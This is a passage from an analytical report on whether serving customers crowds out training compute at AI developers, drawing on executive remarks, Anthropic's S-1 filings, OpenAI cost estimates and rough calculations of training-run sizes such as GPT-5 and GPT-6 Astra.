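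When most of a product's cost is compute, closing it to save money is little different from closing it to free up compute. Either way, OpenAI could have made the same decision without intending to change its research budget.

Sora probably used a modest amount of compute. At Blackwell rents in March and April of $2.31 to $4.08 an hour, $1 million a day would pay for about 10,000 to 18,000 chips. Even if each counts as two or three H100s, that is about 1% to 3% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. The true figure could be somewhat higher, because Sora's costs were its losses plus whatever it earned. Closing the app could help OpenAI serve more coding customers, but it would not have freed nearly enough chips to change the scale of its research.

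Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, spoke more generally in an interview with an investor that spring. She said she spent a lot of time looking for last-minute compute and that OpenAI was making "very tough trades" over things it could not pursue, according to the Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. Those things could have included research projects, but when she discussed difficult choices about compute on the All-In podcast in June, her example was Sora, according to Shortform's *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar on IPO, AI Rivalries, New Device* (2026). Her remarks are therefore better evidence that OpenAI gave up products than that it gave up training.

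### Customers who had to wait

After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Altman published the company's priorities for allocating computing capacity, and the trade publication The Stack reproduced them. Paying ChatGPT users would come first and get more usage than they had before GPT-5. API customers would come second, up to the capacity already allocated and the commitments OpenAI had made to them. Better service for free users was third, and new API demand was last. Altman estimated that OpenAI could support about 30% more API traffic than it had that day, and that its compute fleet would roughly double in five months.

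The list doesn't mention research. OpenAI may have already set aside chips for research and been dividing the rest among customers, or it may have been taking some of the extra capacity from research, as Brockman said it had in March. The list isn't enough to tell which, because Altman was trying to reassure customers and it would have been awkward to tell them that researchers had priority. The technology newsletter Platformer described the backlash over GPT-5 as the largest in OpenAI's history, and the company had spent a week reversing decisions.

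At a dinner with reporters on August 14, 2025, Altman said that OpenAI would always be training its next model but that most of the capacity it was building was for inference, according to Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025). This suggests that inference was crowding out training as a share of OpenAI's compute, consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that development's share of the company's fleet fell that year.

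At the same dinner Altman said, "We have better models, and we just can't offer them", because OpenAI lacked the capacity. Roytburg (2025) quotes the remark from The Verge in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*. Those models already existed, so in this case a shortage of serving compute had prevented their release, not their training. The claim is hard to check because Altman did not name the models. He also had an incentive to say that OpenAI had better models, since GPT-5 had just disappointed many users.

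If he was right, a shortage of serving compute could still affect later training runs. A developer that lacks the compute to serve a very large model has less reason to train one, even if it has enough chips for the run. It might instead train a smaller model on more data, as in the calculations by Sardana and colleagues. OpenAI's move from GPT-4.5, which it could not offer widely at launch, to GPT-5, which had a smaller final training run, is consistent with this. There are other possible reasons for that choice, including better post-training methods.

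Amodei also said in Davos in January 2025 that demand for Claude had risen so much in the previous three months that Anthropic was struggling to keep up, according to the Russian news site Ferra.ru's *Вычислительные мощности не справляются со спросом на ИИ* (2025). He promised improvements soon and said the company might have more than a million chips by 2026, but he did not say that Anthropic had reduced its training. In the spring of 2026, when customers complained about new limits, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote that Anthropic was "prioritizing our customers using our products and API". This is weak evidence that customers ranked above researchers, because he was answering complaints about limits and did not say who had lower priority.

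### Shortage as an argument for investment

Executives at the large cloud companies have described shortages without saying how the available compute should be divided. In remarks collected by Tunguz, Pichai said in February 2026 that capacity was what most worried Google's leaders, and mentioned power, land and supply chains. In October 2025, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said the company might have chips in storage that it couldn't plug in because it lacked finished buildings with power. Earlier that year, Safra Catz, then chief executive of Oracle, said her company was turning customers away or scheduling them for later. These statements are about the total amount of compute, C, and could be true whether training lost chips or was fully protected.

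Developers' statements suggest that a surge in customers can take compute from training for longer than a developer's revenue would imply, because a company that can afford more chips may still have to wait for a data center or a power connection.

OpenAI's executives were also raising money while they described the shortage. The company raised $122 billion in 2026, much of it for infrastructure to meet the demand that Brockman predicted, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*. In May, Friar told Bloomberg Television that OpenAI might raise more capital, even though it had just completed what she called the largest private funding round ever (*OpenAI May Raise More Capital as Compute Crunch Deepens, CFO Says*, 2026). Brockman told Kim in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that there would not be enough compute.

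At a dinner in 2025, Sam Altman said that OpenAI could spend $300 billion on data centres and sell $400 billion in services, and that without the data centres it would keep disappointing its customers. He had reason to stress this demand because he wanted investors to pay for the data centres. He also said that OpenAI made a profit on inference and lost money only because of training. If that was true, serving customers already helped to pay for research. The claim deserves some caution, though, because it also implied to investors that OpenAI could make money if it trained less.

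Anthropic's executives talked more about the risk of buying too much compute. In the interview transcribed by Sozai, Krishna Rao said that the company estimates customer demand from the bottom up and separately considers how much compute it needs to stay at the frontier. He said it sometimes gets demand wrong, so it builds flexibility into its contracts and its use of chips, which would let it move chips in either direction between serving customers and frontier development. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei said that unexpected demand could leave less compute for research, but he was explaining how the economics could work and did not say that this had happened at Anthropic.

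Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder*, a Swedish report based on the Financial Times, describes a November 2026 conversation in which Amodei told Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan, that compute was Anthropic's biggest business dilemma. He warned that buying too much could overstretch the company's finances, because nobody knew how fast technical progress would turn into economic value. In Davos in 2025, Amodei had been worried about having too few chips for customers. Because of the long lead times, a developer can be short of chips and at risk of buying too many at the same time. Anthropic was expected to start selling shares on the Nasdaq on November 19, and investors would want to know why so much of its compute was not earning money from customers.

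## Company accounts: what share of compute goes to serving

A company's accounts are the most direct evidence of how an AI developer divides its compute, because they have to cover everything it spends, while an executive in an interview can choose which shortage to talk about. Anthropic published its accounts in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated October 26. An S-1 is the prospectus that a company must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, before it offers shares to the public.

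### Anthropic in the first half of 2026

Tom's Hardware explains that Anthropic's compute costs fall under three headings. Cost of revenue is the cost of running Claude for paying customers. Research and development is mostly compute for training and experiments, and it includes employees' own use of Claude. Sales and marketing includes the cut that cloud platforms take for reselling Claude, and apparently also the compute for free users. Anthropic also gives a total for compute and infrastructure, which Tom's Hardware used to estimate how much went to each purpose.

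| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | 14-fold | filed |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8-fold | filed |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 2.3-fold | filed |
| Serving free users, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | 5.4-fold | estimated |
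| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 4.9-fold | estimated |

Serving paying customers accounted for at most 44% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% a year later. Tom's Hardware treats these percentages as upper limits, presumably because cost of revenue can include non-compute expenses such as customer support. Including free users, the serving share fell from at most 49% to at most 34%. About 70% of the increase in compute spending went to training, research and internal use.

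Demand for Claude rose sharply over the same period. In early 2025, each dollar that Anthropic spent on serving paying customers brought in $1.14, and a year later it brought in $6.85. This sixfold increase may have come partly from serving each token more cheaply or selling more of the expensive models. Anthropic had also paid for its chips in advance, so additional customers may have filled idle capacity. If half the serving capacity was idle in 2025, filling it would explain a factor of two.

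The low share understates how much compute customers wanted. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with more demand than it could serve. Tom's Hardware concluded that a lack of supply, as well as better efficiency, had held serving costs down. If customers and free users had wanted 50% more than they got in the first half of 2026, serving all of them at the same cost per token would have raised serving costs from $3.0 billion to $4.5 billion. The serving share would then have been 51%, slightly higher than a year earlier.

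### The third quarter

On November 2, Anthropic filed an amendment with results for July to September, which Rijo notes are unaudited. Revenue reached $17.0 billion, but quarterly growth slowed to 47%, from 144% in the previous quarter, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* reports that compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion, 382% more than a year earlier.

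The table reconstructs the earlier quarters from the half-year totals and two growth rates. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* reports that revenue rose 1,368% and compute costs rose 300% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. The compute figure for the fourth quarter of 2025 comes from subtracting the year's other quarters from a full-year bill of $7.3 billion, a Wall Street Journal figure quoted by the blog thezvi.

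| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.4 billion | $0.9 billion | $0.40 |
| Q2 2025 | $0.8 billion | $1.4 billion | $0.57 |
| Q3 2025 | $1.4 billion | $2.1 billion | $0.67 |
| Q4 2025 | $2.1 billion | $2.9 billion | $0.71 |
| Q1 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 |
| Q2 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
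| Q3 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.71 |

Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* separately reports that compute costs rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, over the first nine months of the year, which agrees with the quarterly figures.

Until the summer of 2026, revenue grew faster than the compute bill. In the third quarter, the bill grew by 78% and revenue by 47%. Lower prices explain a small part of the difference. According to Nolan, contractual discounts and price cuts on new models reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by 52%.

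The bigger reason is that Anthropic used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, half of the quarter's total. The other $4.9 billion was less than Anthropic's entire compute bill for the second quarter, so the expensive short-term capacity probably accounts for most of the increase. Anthropic's computing capacity must have grown more slowly than its spending, which rose by 78%. If short-term compute cost twice as much as compute under long contracts, and Anthropic had used none of it in the second quarter, its capacity rose by about a third.

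Whether the serving share kept falling depends on who used the additional chips. Suppose Anthropic divided its $4.9 billion of longer-term compute as it had divided its compute in the first half of the year, with about a third for serving. If all the short-term compute went to customers and free users, serving took about two-thirds of the total. Spending on development and internal use would then have fallen from about $3.7 billion in the second quarter to $3.2 billion, which would be absolute crowding out. If Anthropic instead divided the short-term compute the same way as the rest, that spending rose to $6.6 billion.

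The truth is probably between these extremes. Anthropic buys short-term compute when demand exceeds the capacity it has already ordered, which suggests that much of this compute went to serving. But Krishna Rao, the company's finance chief, has said that Anthropic keeps a minimum amount of compute for model development, so it would have been reluctant to let development shrink. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes stock-based pay and the charges for matching employees' donations, fell from 19% to 15%, but this doesn't show how the compute was split. Serving and research both count as operating costs, so the expensive chips would have reduced the margin by the same amount whichever they were used for.

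The Tribune reports that Anthropic expects to use even more short-term compute in the near term. The split from the first half of 2026 may therefore be a poor guide to the following months, when the company depended much more on chips rented at short notice.

### OpenAI in 2024 and 2025

Outsiders have only estimates of how OpenAI splits its compute spending, because the company filed for a share offering confidentially and postponed it to 2027. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for development and $2 billion on inference in 2024, which puts the serving share at about 29%. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates a roughly even split. Development took about $9 billion that year, so inference would have cost about the same.

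OpenAI's spending on serving therefore grew 4.5-fold in a year, while its spending on development grew 1.8-fold. Serving took about $7 billion of the roughly $11 billion increase in its compute spending. A year later, serving paying customers and free users took only about 30% of the increase at Anthropic.

The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified them. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, gives the main totals, which are reported figures rather than filed ones. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. It paid Microsoft close to half of those costs, including about 81% of its cost of revenue.

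These totals allow a rough check of Epoch AI's estimate. If serving cost $9 billion and OpenAI paid Microsoft 81% of that, Microsoft received about $7 billion for serving. OpenAI paid Microsoft close to half of $34 billion in total, or a little under $17 billion, so about $9 billion would be left for everything else it bought from Microsoft, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate for development. The agreement is encouraging, but the check is only rough because OpenAI also rented chips from other companies, some of its payments to Microsoft may have been for things other than compute, and cost of revenue may leave out the cost of serving free users.

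Free users matter more at OpenAI than at Anthropic because most people who use ChatGPT don't pay for it. A share based only on paying customers could miss a large part of OpenAI's serving. Epoch AI's estimate covers all inference, so it is best compared with Anthropic's share including free users, at most 34% in the first half of 2026.

The estimate for OpenAI also leaves out the compute Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models itself. If OpenAI has 100 units of compute and uses 50 for serving, Microsoft may need up to 25 more for its own serving. Including all 25 would raise the serving share from 50% to 60% (75 of 125 units).

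### MiniMax and Z.ai

Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (the name Zhipu uses abroad), listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. In the latest periods their listing documents covered, both spent more than three times their revenue on research and development, and both sold their products for more than they cost to provide.

This gives a rough upper limit on the serving share. Suppose a company has revenue of 10 and spends 30 on research, of which 20 is compute. Serving paying customers costs less than 10, so it takes less than a third of the compute. The share would be higher if compute made up less of the research budget, or if free users' compute appeared under another heading.

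Z.ai's share is low because most of its revenue came from installing models on customers' own machines. Those customers supply the chips for inference, so they can use Z.ai's models heavily without taking any compute from its researchers.

MiniMax and Z.ai had low sales compared with their research budgets. Lin Junyang's team at Alibaba, by contrast, supplied models to the customers of a large cloud business, and he said that delivery took most of the compute.

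| Company | Period | Serving share of compute spending | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, paying customers only | First half of 2025 | at most 44% | filed |
| Anthropic, paying customers only | First half of 2026 | at most 27% | filed |
| Anthropic, with free users | First half of 2025 | at most 49% | partly filed, partly estimated |
| Anthropic, with free users | First half of 2026 | at most 34% | partly filed, partly estimated |
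| OpenAI | 2024 | about 29% | estimated |
| OpenAI | 2025 | about 50% | estimated |
| MiniMax | Before its listing | probably under a third | estimated from filed totals |
| Z.ai | Before its listing | probably under a third | estimated from filed totals |

The share of compute used for serving rose at OpenAI in 2025, while Anthropic's share in the first half of 2026 was well below its level a year earlier. The periods overlap only partly, so an industry-wide change could explain some of the difference. The two companies also have different customers. OpenAI serves a very large number of people who pay nothing or a fixed fee, while much of Anthropic's growth came from businesses, many of which pay by the token. A business that pays by the token brings in more revenue per chip-hour than a free user does.

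### How large the errors would have to be

Anthropic's figures are in dollars, but researchers and customers compete for chip-hours. Serving's share of spending equals its share of chip-hours only if an hour on a serving chip costs as much as an hour on a training chip. Anthropic may serve customers on older, cheaper chips and keep the newest ones for training, so serving would take a larger share of chip-hours than of spending. If chip-hours for serving and development cost the same in 2025, a development chip-hour would have to cost nearly 1.9 times as much as a serving one in 2026 for serving's share of chip-hours to stay at 49% while its share of spending fell to 34%. A difference of that size is possible between generations of chips, but a newer chip also does more computing in an hour, so development would still have gained computing power.

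The serving share is also uncertain because Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides its shared chips between training, research and serving. If a cluster serves customers by day and generates rollouts at night, accountants could split its cost by hours of use or charge all of it to the purpose for which Anthropic bought the cluster. Switching methods between 2025 and 2026 would change the reported serving share even if every chip kept doing the same work.

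Employees' use of Claude makes the development figure too high. Financial Express reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. Heavy internal use could therefore have caused part of the apparent growth in development.

If Anthropic had no internal use in the first half of 2025, internal use a year later would have to have cost about $1.3 billion for the share that went to building models to have stayed the same. It would have to have cost more than $4.7 billion for the amount that went to building models to have fallen. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September. If each had used $300 worth of tokens every working day for half a year, the highest daily allowance reported at Apple, the total would be about $200 million at customer prices, and less at Anthropic's own cost. Anthropic's researchers could use far more than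 Apple's engineers, especially if they leave agents running overnight, but internal use would have to be more than six times this estimate to cancel the fall in the serving share, and more than 20 times to reverse the growth in compute for building models.

Some of this internal use also helps develop the next model, for example when Claude writes experiment code that an engineer would otherwise have written. It makes sense to count this inference separately from training when estimating how many chips are left for a training run, but it would be misleading to count it as compute used to serve customers.

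Sales through cloud platforms affect revenue more than they affect the serving share. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, First Read*, notes that Anthropic records these sales gross, so its revenue includes the platform's cut. Anthropic then deducts the cut as a sales expense, which makes serving look more profitable than it is. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept 85% of its revenue after serving costs, and 66% after also subtracting partner fees and marketing.

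The serving share is a ratio of two costs, so recording revenue gross does not change it directly. But the share would be too low if part of the platforms' cut paid for the chips on which they run Claude. Partner fees and marketing came to about $3.1 billion in the half-year, more than Anthropic's whole cost of revenue. Around $2.7 billion of that would have to be serving compute to bring the share back to 49%, which is hard to believe because the $3.1 billion also has to cover the platforms' commission and Anthropic's advertising. A smaller amount is possible, and $1 billion would raise the share from 34% to about 40%.

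Efficiency gains can lower the share of compute that goes to serving even while users remain short of compute. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, cost about 40% less per task than Opus 5, and that Fable 5.1 cost about 25% less than Fable 5 on typical workloads. It attributed both reductions to lower prices and better efficiency, and said it had preserved its margins. If its profit on each dollar of sales did not change, its own cost per task must have fallen by about the same proportion as the price.

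Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and uses 30 of them to complete 300 tasks a day, while customers want 600. If each task then needs 40% less compute, the developer can complete the same 300 tasks with 18 units and give the other 12 to its researchers. The serving share drops from 30% to 18%, and half of the demand is still unmet. If the developer leaves all 30 units in serving instead, it can complete 500 tasks a day, and the share stays at 30%. A falling share can therefore reflect a decision to use the freed compute for research, even when customers want more than the developer serves.

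No single error looks large enough to account for the fall in Anthropic's serving share, but several smaller ones together could account for most of it. If internal use cost $0.5 billion, hidden serving compute at cloud platforms came to $0.5 billion, and a development chip-hour cost 1.3 times as much as a serving chip-hour, then serving took about 46% of the chip-hours that did not go to internal use. That is only three percentage points below the ceiling for the first half of 2025. The growth in development compute is much harder to attribute to errors. Even with $0.5 billion subtracted for internal use, Anthropic's spending on training and research was 4.5 times what it was a year earlier.

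### Crowding out at Anthropic and OpenAI

There was no absolute crowding out at either company over the periods the figures cover. Development spending grew 4.9-fold at Anthropic and 1.8-fold at OpenAI, and chip prices did not rise nearly enough to offset either increase. Yearly and half-yearly totals can still hide a shorter loss of development compute, such as the one Greg Brockman described at OpenAI in March 2025. At Anthropic, the third quarter of 2026 is the most likely time for such a loss.

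Development fell from about 71% of OpenAI's compute spending to about half in 2025, which supports share crowding out. Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026 are evidence against it, because development's share rose from at least 51% to at least 66%. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai don't track how the share changed over time, so they can only show that serving was not yet using most of their compute when they went public.

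How much serving customers crowds out research depends on how many chips each company would have had without the additional demand. Chips have lead times of 12 to 18 months, so Anthropic ordered most of those it used in the first half of 2026 between mid-2024 and mid-2025, when its revenue was less than $1 billion a quarter. Anthropic expected to grow when it placed those orders, but it could not have based them on sales it had not yet made. The surge in demand in early 2026 can therefore have added only a little to that half-year's supply of chips, mainly through short-term purchases. Each additional chip used to serve customers was probably one that researchers would otherwise have had.

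The loss cannot have been very large, though, because Anthropic spent only about $3.0 billion on serving. If it had served no customers or free users and given all of that compute to its researchers, its development spending would have been $8.95 billion instead of $5.93 billion, an increase of about half. Development spending was already growing by half every three months, so the company would have been about three months ahead in development compute, but only until it could no longer pay for more.

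By the same calculation, serving could have delayed OpenAI's development by much more than Anthropic's, if customers' payments did not help fund the chips. Giving researchers all of OpenAI's inference compute in 2025 would have doubled development spending from $9 billion to about $18 billion. That spending was growing only 1.8-fold a year, so the increase equals about 14 months of growth.

Revenue from customers has helped Anthropic pay for development compute. In the first half of 2025, it had no revenue left after paying for serving, partner fees, marketing and free users. A year later it had about $10 billion left, 1.7 times what it spent on development compute, though that money also had to cover salaries and other costs. OpenAI's 2025 revenue exceeded the inference cost implied by Epoch AI's figures by about $4 billion, which was less than half of what it spent on development compute,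 so its investors had to pay for the rest.

However, having money does not guarantee more chips. By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to prospectus figures reproduced by thezvi. With that much money and a queue of customers, it would presumably have bought more compute if suppliers could have delivered it at an acceptable price. Payments from additional customers could therefore do little to relieve the shortage in those months. They helped more in the third quarter, when Anthropic found $5.0 billion of short-term capacity to rent at a premium.

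Investors' willingness to supply such sums also depends on demand. In *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17, Anthropic proposes to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each. That would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees, about three times what it spent on compute in the first nine months of the year. Without the surge in demand, Anthropic might have had slightly more compute for development in early 2026, but it would have been much less able to order chips for 2027 and 2028. By the time it filed the amendment of November 2, it had committed to about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure.

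The share of OpenAI's compute used for development fell from 71% to 50%, so the additional demand left more compute for development only if it raised total compute by at least 43%. OpenAI spent about $18 billion on compute in 2025. Assuming it would still have used 71% for development, its researchers ended up with more compute if it would have spent less than about $12.6 billion without the additional demand, and with less if it would have spent more.

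A budget of $12.6 billion would have been 1.8 times what OpenAI spent in 2024. Investors might have financed that much growth solely on the promise of better models, as they had financed most of OpenAI's development until then. But they were also watching ChatGPT's sales, and OpenAI would have found it harder to raise the money if those sales had stopped growing. OpenAI's accounts are therefore compatible with either answer, even though they give the clearest case of share crowding out.

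## The record of training runs

OpenAI and Anthropic both spent more on development compute as demand rose, but a developer with a growing budget can still make its final runs smaller. OpenAI appears to have done so with GPT-5, which it released in August 2025, after GPT-4.5 in February. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5's final run very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5's. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of either model, so the comparison rests on indirect evidence. Before GPT-5, training compute had grown roughly 100-fold with each whole number in the GPT series.

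### Why GPT-5's final run was smaller

Epoch AI's explanation is that the returns to different kinds of training changed. Until about September 2024, most developers used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Researchers then found the reinforcement learning methods behind reasoning models. With these methods, tripling post-training compute improved a model at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, and required far less additional compute because post-training started from a low level.

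Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let a developer cut pre-training about tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a model like GPT-4.5 costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training give equal performance, so the total drops from $202 million to $22 million. These are round numbers, and the real saving varies by benchmark.

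This explains how OpenAI could make a better model with less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and get an even better one. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time and data, and hadn't run the experiments it needed. Reinforcement learning experiments are slower and more expensive on larger models. OpenAI was also under pressure to release a model, because Anthropic's models had been beating its own at coding and many people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023.

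### Serving demand as a rival explanation

OpenAI was short of serving chips in the same months, so customer demand is another possible explanation for the smaller size of GPT-5's final run. Demand could have tied up chips that the run needed, or made a large model too expensive to offer.

A general lack of chips is unlikely to be the reason. Repeating GPT-4.5's pre-training would have cost $200 million by Epoch AI's illustrative figure, about 2% of the $9 billion that OpenAI was on course to spend on development compute in 2025. Training xAI's Grok 4 cost roughly $500 million by Epoch AI's estimate, which would still have been less than 6% of that spending.

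Epoch AI lists a shortage of compute for experiments among the reasons for GPT-5's smaller training run. Greg Brockman has said that OpenAI moved research chips to serving users in March 2025, five months before it released GPT-5. If that delayed experiments with the new post-training methods, user demand affected GPT-5, though not by taking chips from its final run. Brockman didn't connect the move to GPT-5, and the loss of chips may have been too brief to matter.

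The cost of serving is harder to rule out as a reason for GPT-5's smaller training budget. OpenAI had recently been unable to offer GPT-4.5 widely at launch. Epoch AI accepts that OpenAI may have wanted a model that was cheaper to run, but is unsure how much this mattered. OpenAI could have trained a large model, distilled it by training a smaller model to imitate it, and served only the smaller one. Calculations by Sardana and colleagues also imply that heavy demand favours a small model trained for longer, which takes more training compute. Serving costs therefore explain GPT-5's smaller size better than its smaller training budget.

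The timing is also evidence against demand as the main cause. In the two and a half years after GPT-4 was released in March 2023, most of the best models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times its training compute. Much of that period came before reasoning models and agents raised demand. The largest training runs by any developer grew about fivefold a year, but some of them, such as the run for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, produced models that were no better than their rivals.

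xAI carried out the largest training run with a public estimate, even though it had the smallest fleet of the five developers that Epoch AI tracks. At the end of 2025 it had about 615,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of OpenAI's total. Although xAI also had far fewer users, which fits the view that serving users holds back training at OpenAI, it managed the run with a third of the chips, so it is doubtful that OpenAI lacked the chips for a similar one.

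### GPT-6 Astra

Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with GPT-6. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If post-training started at 1% of pre-training compute, the two would be equal after eight months. From then on, a developer could triple post-training compute only by greatly increasing its whole training budget. Epoch AI also noted that OpenAI was about to receive many more chips, but warned that good training data and tasks for reinforcement learning might run short.

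The evidence so far supports the forecast. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and described its training run as the company's largest ever, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The run used more than 100,000 GPUs at OpenAI's Stargate site in Texas. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said OpenAI had never trained on so many before. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said they were Grace Blackwell chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). "Largest" could refer to the number of chips rather than total FLOP, but Astra used so many chips of this generation that it probably exceeded GPT-4.5 in both.

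Nobody appears to have published a training compute estimate for Astra or any other closed frontier model released in 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) says its data on closed frontier models is limited after early 2025. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run.

By a rough calculation, 100,000 Blackwell chips running for 90 days at 40% of their rated 16-bit speed would perform about 7.7 × 10^26 FLOP, one and a half times Grok 4's total. Each chip has about 2.5 times the arithmetic speed of an H100, so together they equal about 250,000 H100s. If the largest runs had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4's release in July 2025, they would have reached about 3.3 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026, more than four times the Blackwell estimate. Astra could therefore be OpenAI's largest run and still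 fall well short of the trend.

It could also be close to the trend, because OpenAI has disclosed neither how long the run lasted nor what number format it used. Training in 8-bit arithmetic would double the chips' rated speed, and running for 180 days would double the total again, to 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP. OpenAI's developer page for the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a knowledge cut-off of April 30, 2026, so some of the training must have taken place after that date. Sam Altman said on March 12 that OpenAI was training "what I think will be the best model in the world" at its first site in Abilene, Texas. The web page *GPT 6*, which collects such remarks, includes a guess that he meant GPT-6. If so, the run lasted at least seven weeks, but he may have been talking about an earlier model.

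Problems with new hardware may have delayed OpenAI's largest training run more than customer demand did. Stratechery's interviewer suggested to Brockman that a difficult start with Nvidia's new systems had made it harder to release very large models on time, but that the systems were now working. Brockman answered "Yes, yes" without elaborating. He also said that OpenAI was "so compute bottlenecked" that it had to choose which projects to pursue, and gave the closure of Sora, a product for users, as an example. According to *GPT 6*, Altman explained the same decision in April by saying that OpenAI needed to concentrate its compute and product capacity on the next generation of "automated researchers and companies". That could mean training new models, serving them or both.

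### Final runs as a share of development compute

How much a loss of chips would hurt the final run depends partly on the run's share of the development budget. Denain and Wu estimated that share for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, taking the two Chinese companies' research compute costs from their listing documents. The dollar amounts for final runs below follow from Denain and Wu's percentages.

| Company | Spending period | Models counted | Development compute | Final runs | Final runs' share |
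|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | April 2024 to March 2025 | $5 billion | $480 million | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | January to December 2025 | $141 million | $32 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 | $216 million | $27 million | 12.3% |

Denain and Wu matched each year of spending with models released three months later, because developers pay for a model's training before they release it. This choice matters most for OpenAI, which probably paid for most of GPT-4.5's training in 2024 but released it in February 2025. A count of models released in 2024 would leave it out.

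For the two Chinese companies, they started from Epoch AI's estimates of each model's training FLOP and converted these into dollars:

cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's rated speed that the run achieves, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. The chip is Nvidia's H800, which performs up to 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second. For example, a training run of 10^24 FLOP at 25% utilisation would need about 1.1 million chip-hours, which would cost about $2.2 million at $2 per chip-hour.

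Neither the utilisation nor the price is known exactly. Denain and Wu used ranges of roughly 15% to 35% for utilisation in pre-training and $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for the price, and repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn at random. The main text gives a utilisation of 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, while the appendix gives 1% to 10%. The difference matters because halving the utilisation doubles the estimated cost of that part of a run.

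MiniMax's high share depends heavily on its video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, the company's share falls to about 12%, close to the other two. The 12% figure is too low, because total development spending still includes whatever MiniMax spent on video research. Z.ai's share is probably a little too high, because the disclosed spending leaves out research hardware that the company owned or leased itself.

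All of these are shares of spending. Final runs keep chips busier than experiments do, so their share of the computation is larger. For example, if a final run takes 10% of spending and uses chips at 40% utilisation, while everything else averages 20% utilisation, the final run accounts for 18% of the operations.

The share of OpenAI's development compute that went to final runs probably fell in 2025. If the company spent the same $480 million on final runs as the year before, they made up only about 5% of its $9 billion of development compute. A developer that learns from its competitors may need fewer experiments, so final runs would make up a higher share. This could explain MiniMax's figure, but Z.ai doesn't fit the pattern. Denain and Wu had data on only three companies and drew no firm conclusion.

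### How large a run could OpenAI's fleet support?

Epoch AI estimated how many AI chips OpenAI had from the power capacity of its data centres, which OpenAI put at 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Using assumptions about which generations of Nvidia chips used that power, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 (90% confidence interval: 1.25 million to 2.19 million).

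OpenAI's spending supports a similar estimate. The company reportedly paid $16 billion for cloud compute in 2025, when its fleet averaged roughly 0.9 to 1.1 million H100-equivalents. That is about $1.70 to $2.00 per H100-equivalent per hour, which is plausible because an H100 rented for about $2 an hour at the start of 2026.

Suppose OpenAI had used half of that fleet, roughly its development share, for a single run of 90 days. An H100 performs up to 9.89 × 10^14 16-bit operations a second, and 90 days are 7.8 million seconds. At 40% utilisation, the total is

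850,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP.

This is about five times Grok 4's compute, which was also the largest published estimate in September 2025. The confidence interval for the fleet gives a range of about four to seven times. The table compares other ways of using the same fleet, again for 90 days at 40% utilisation.

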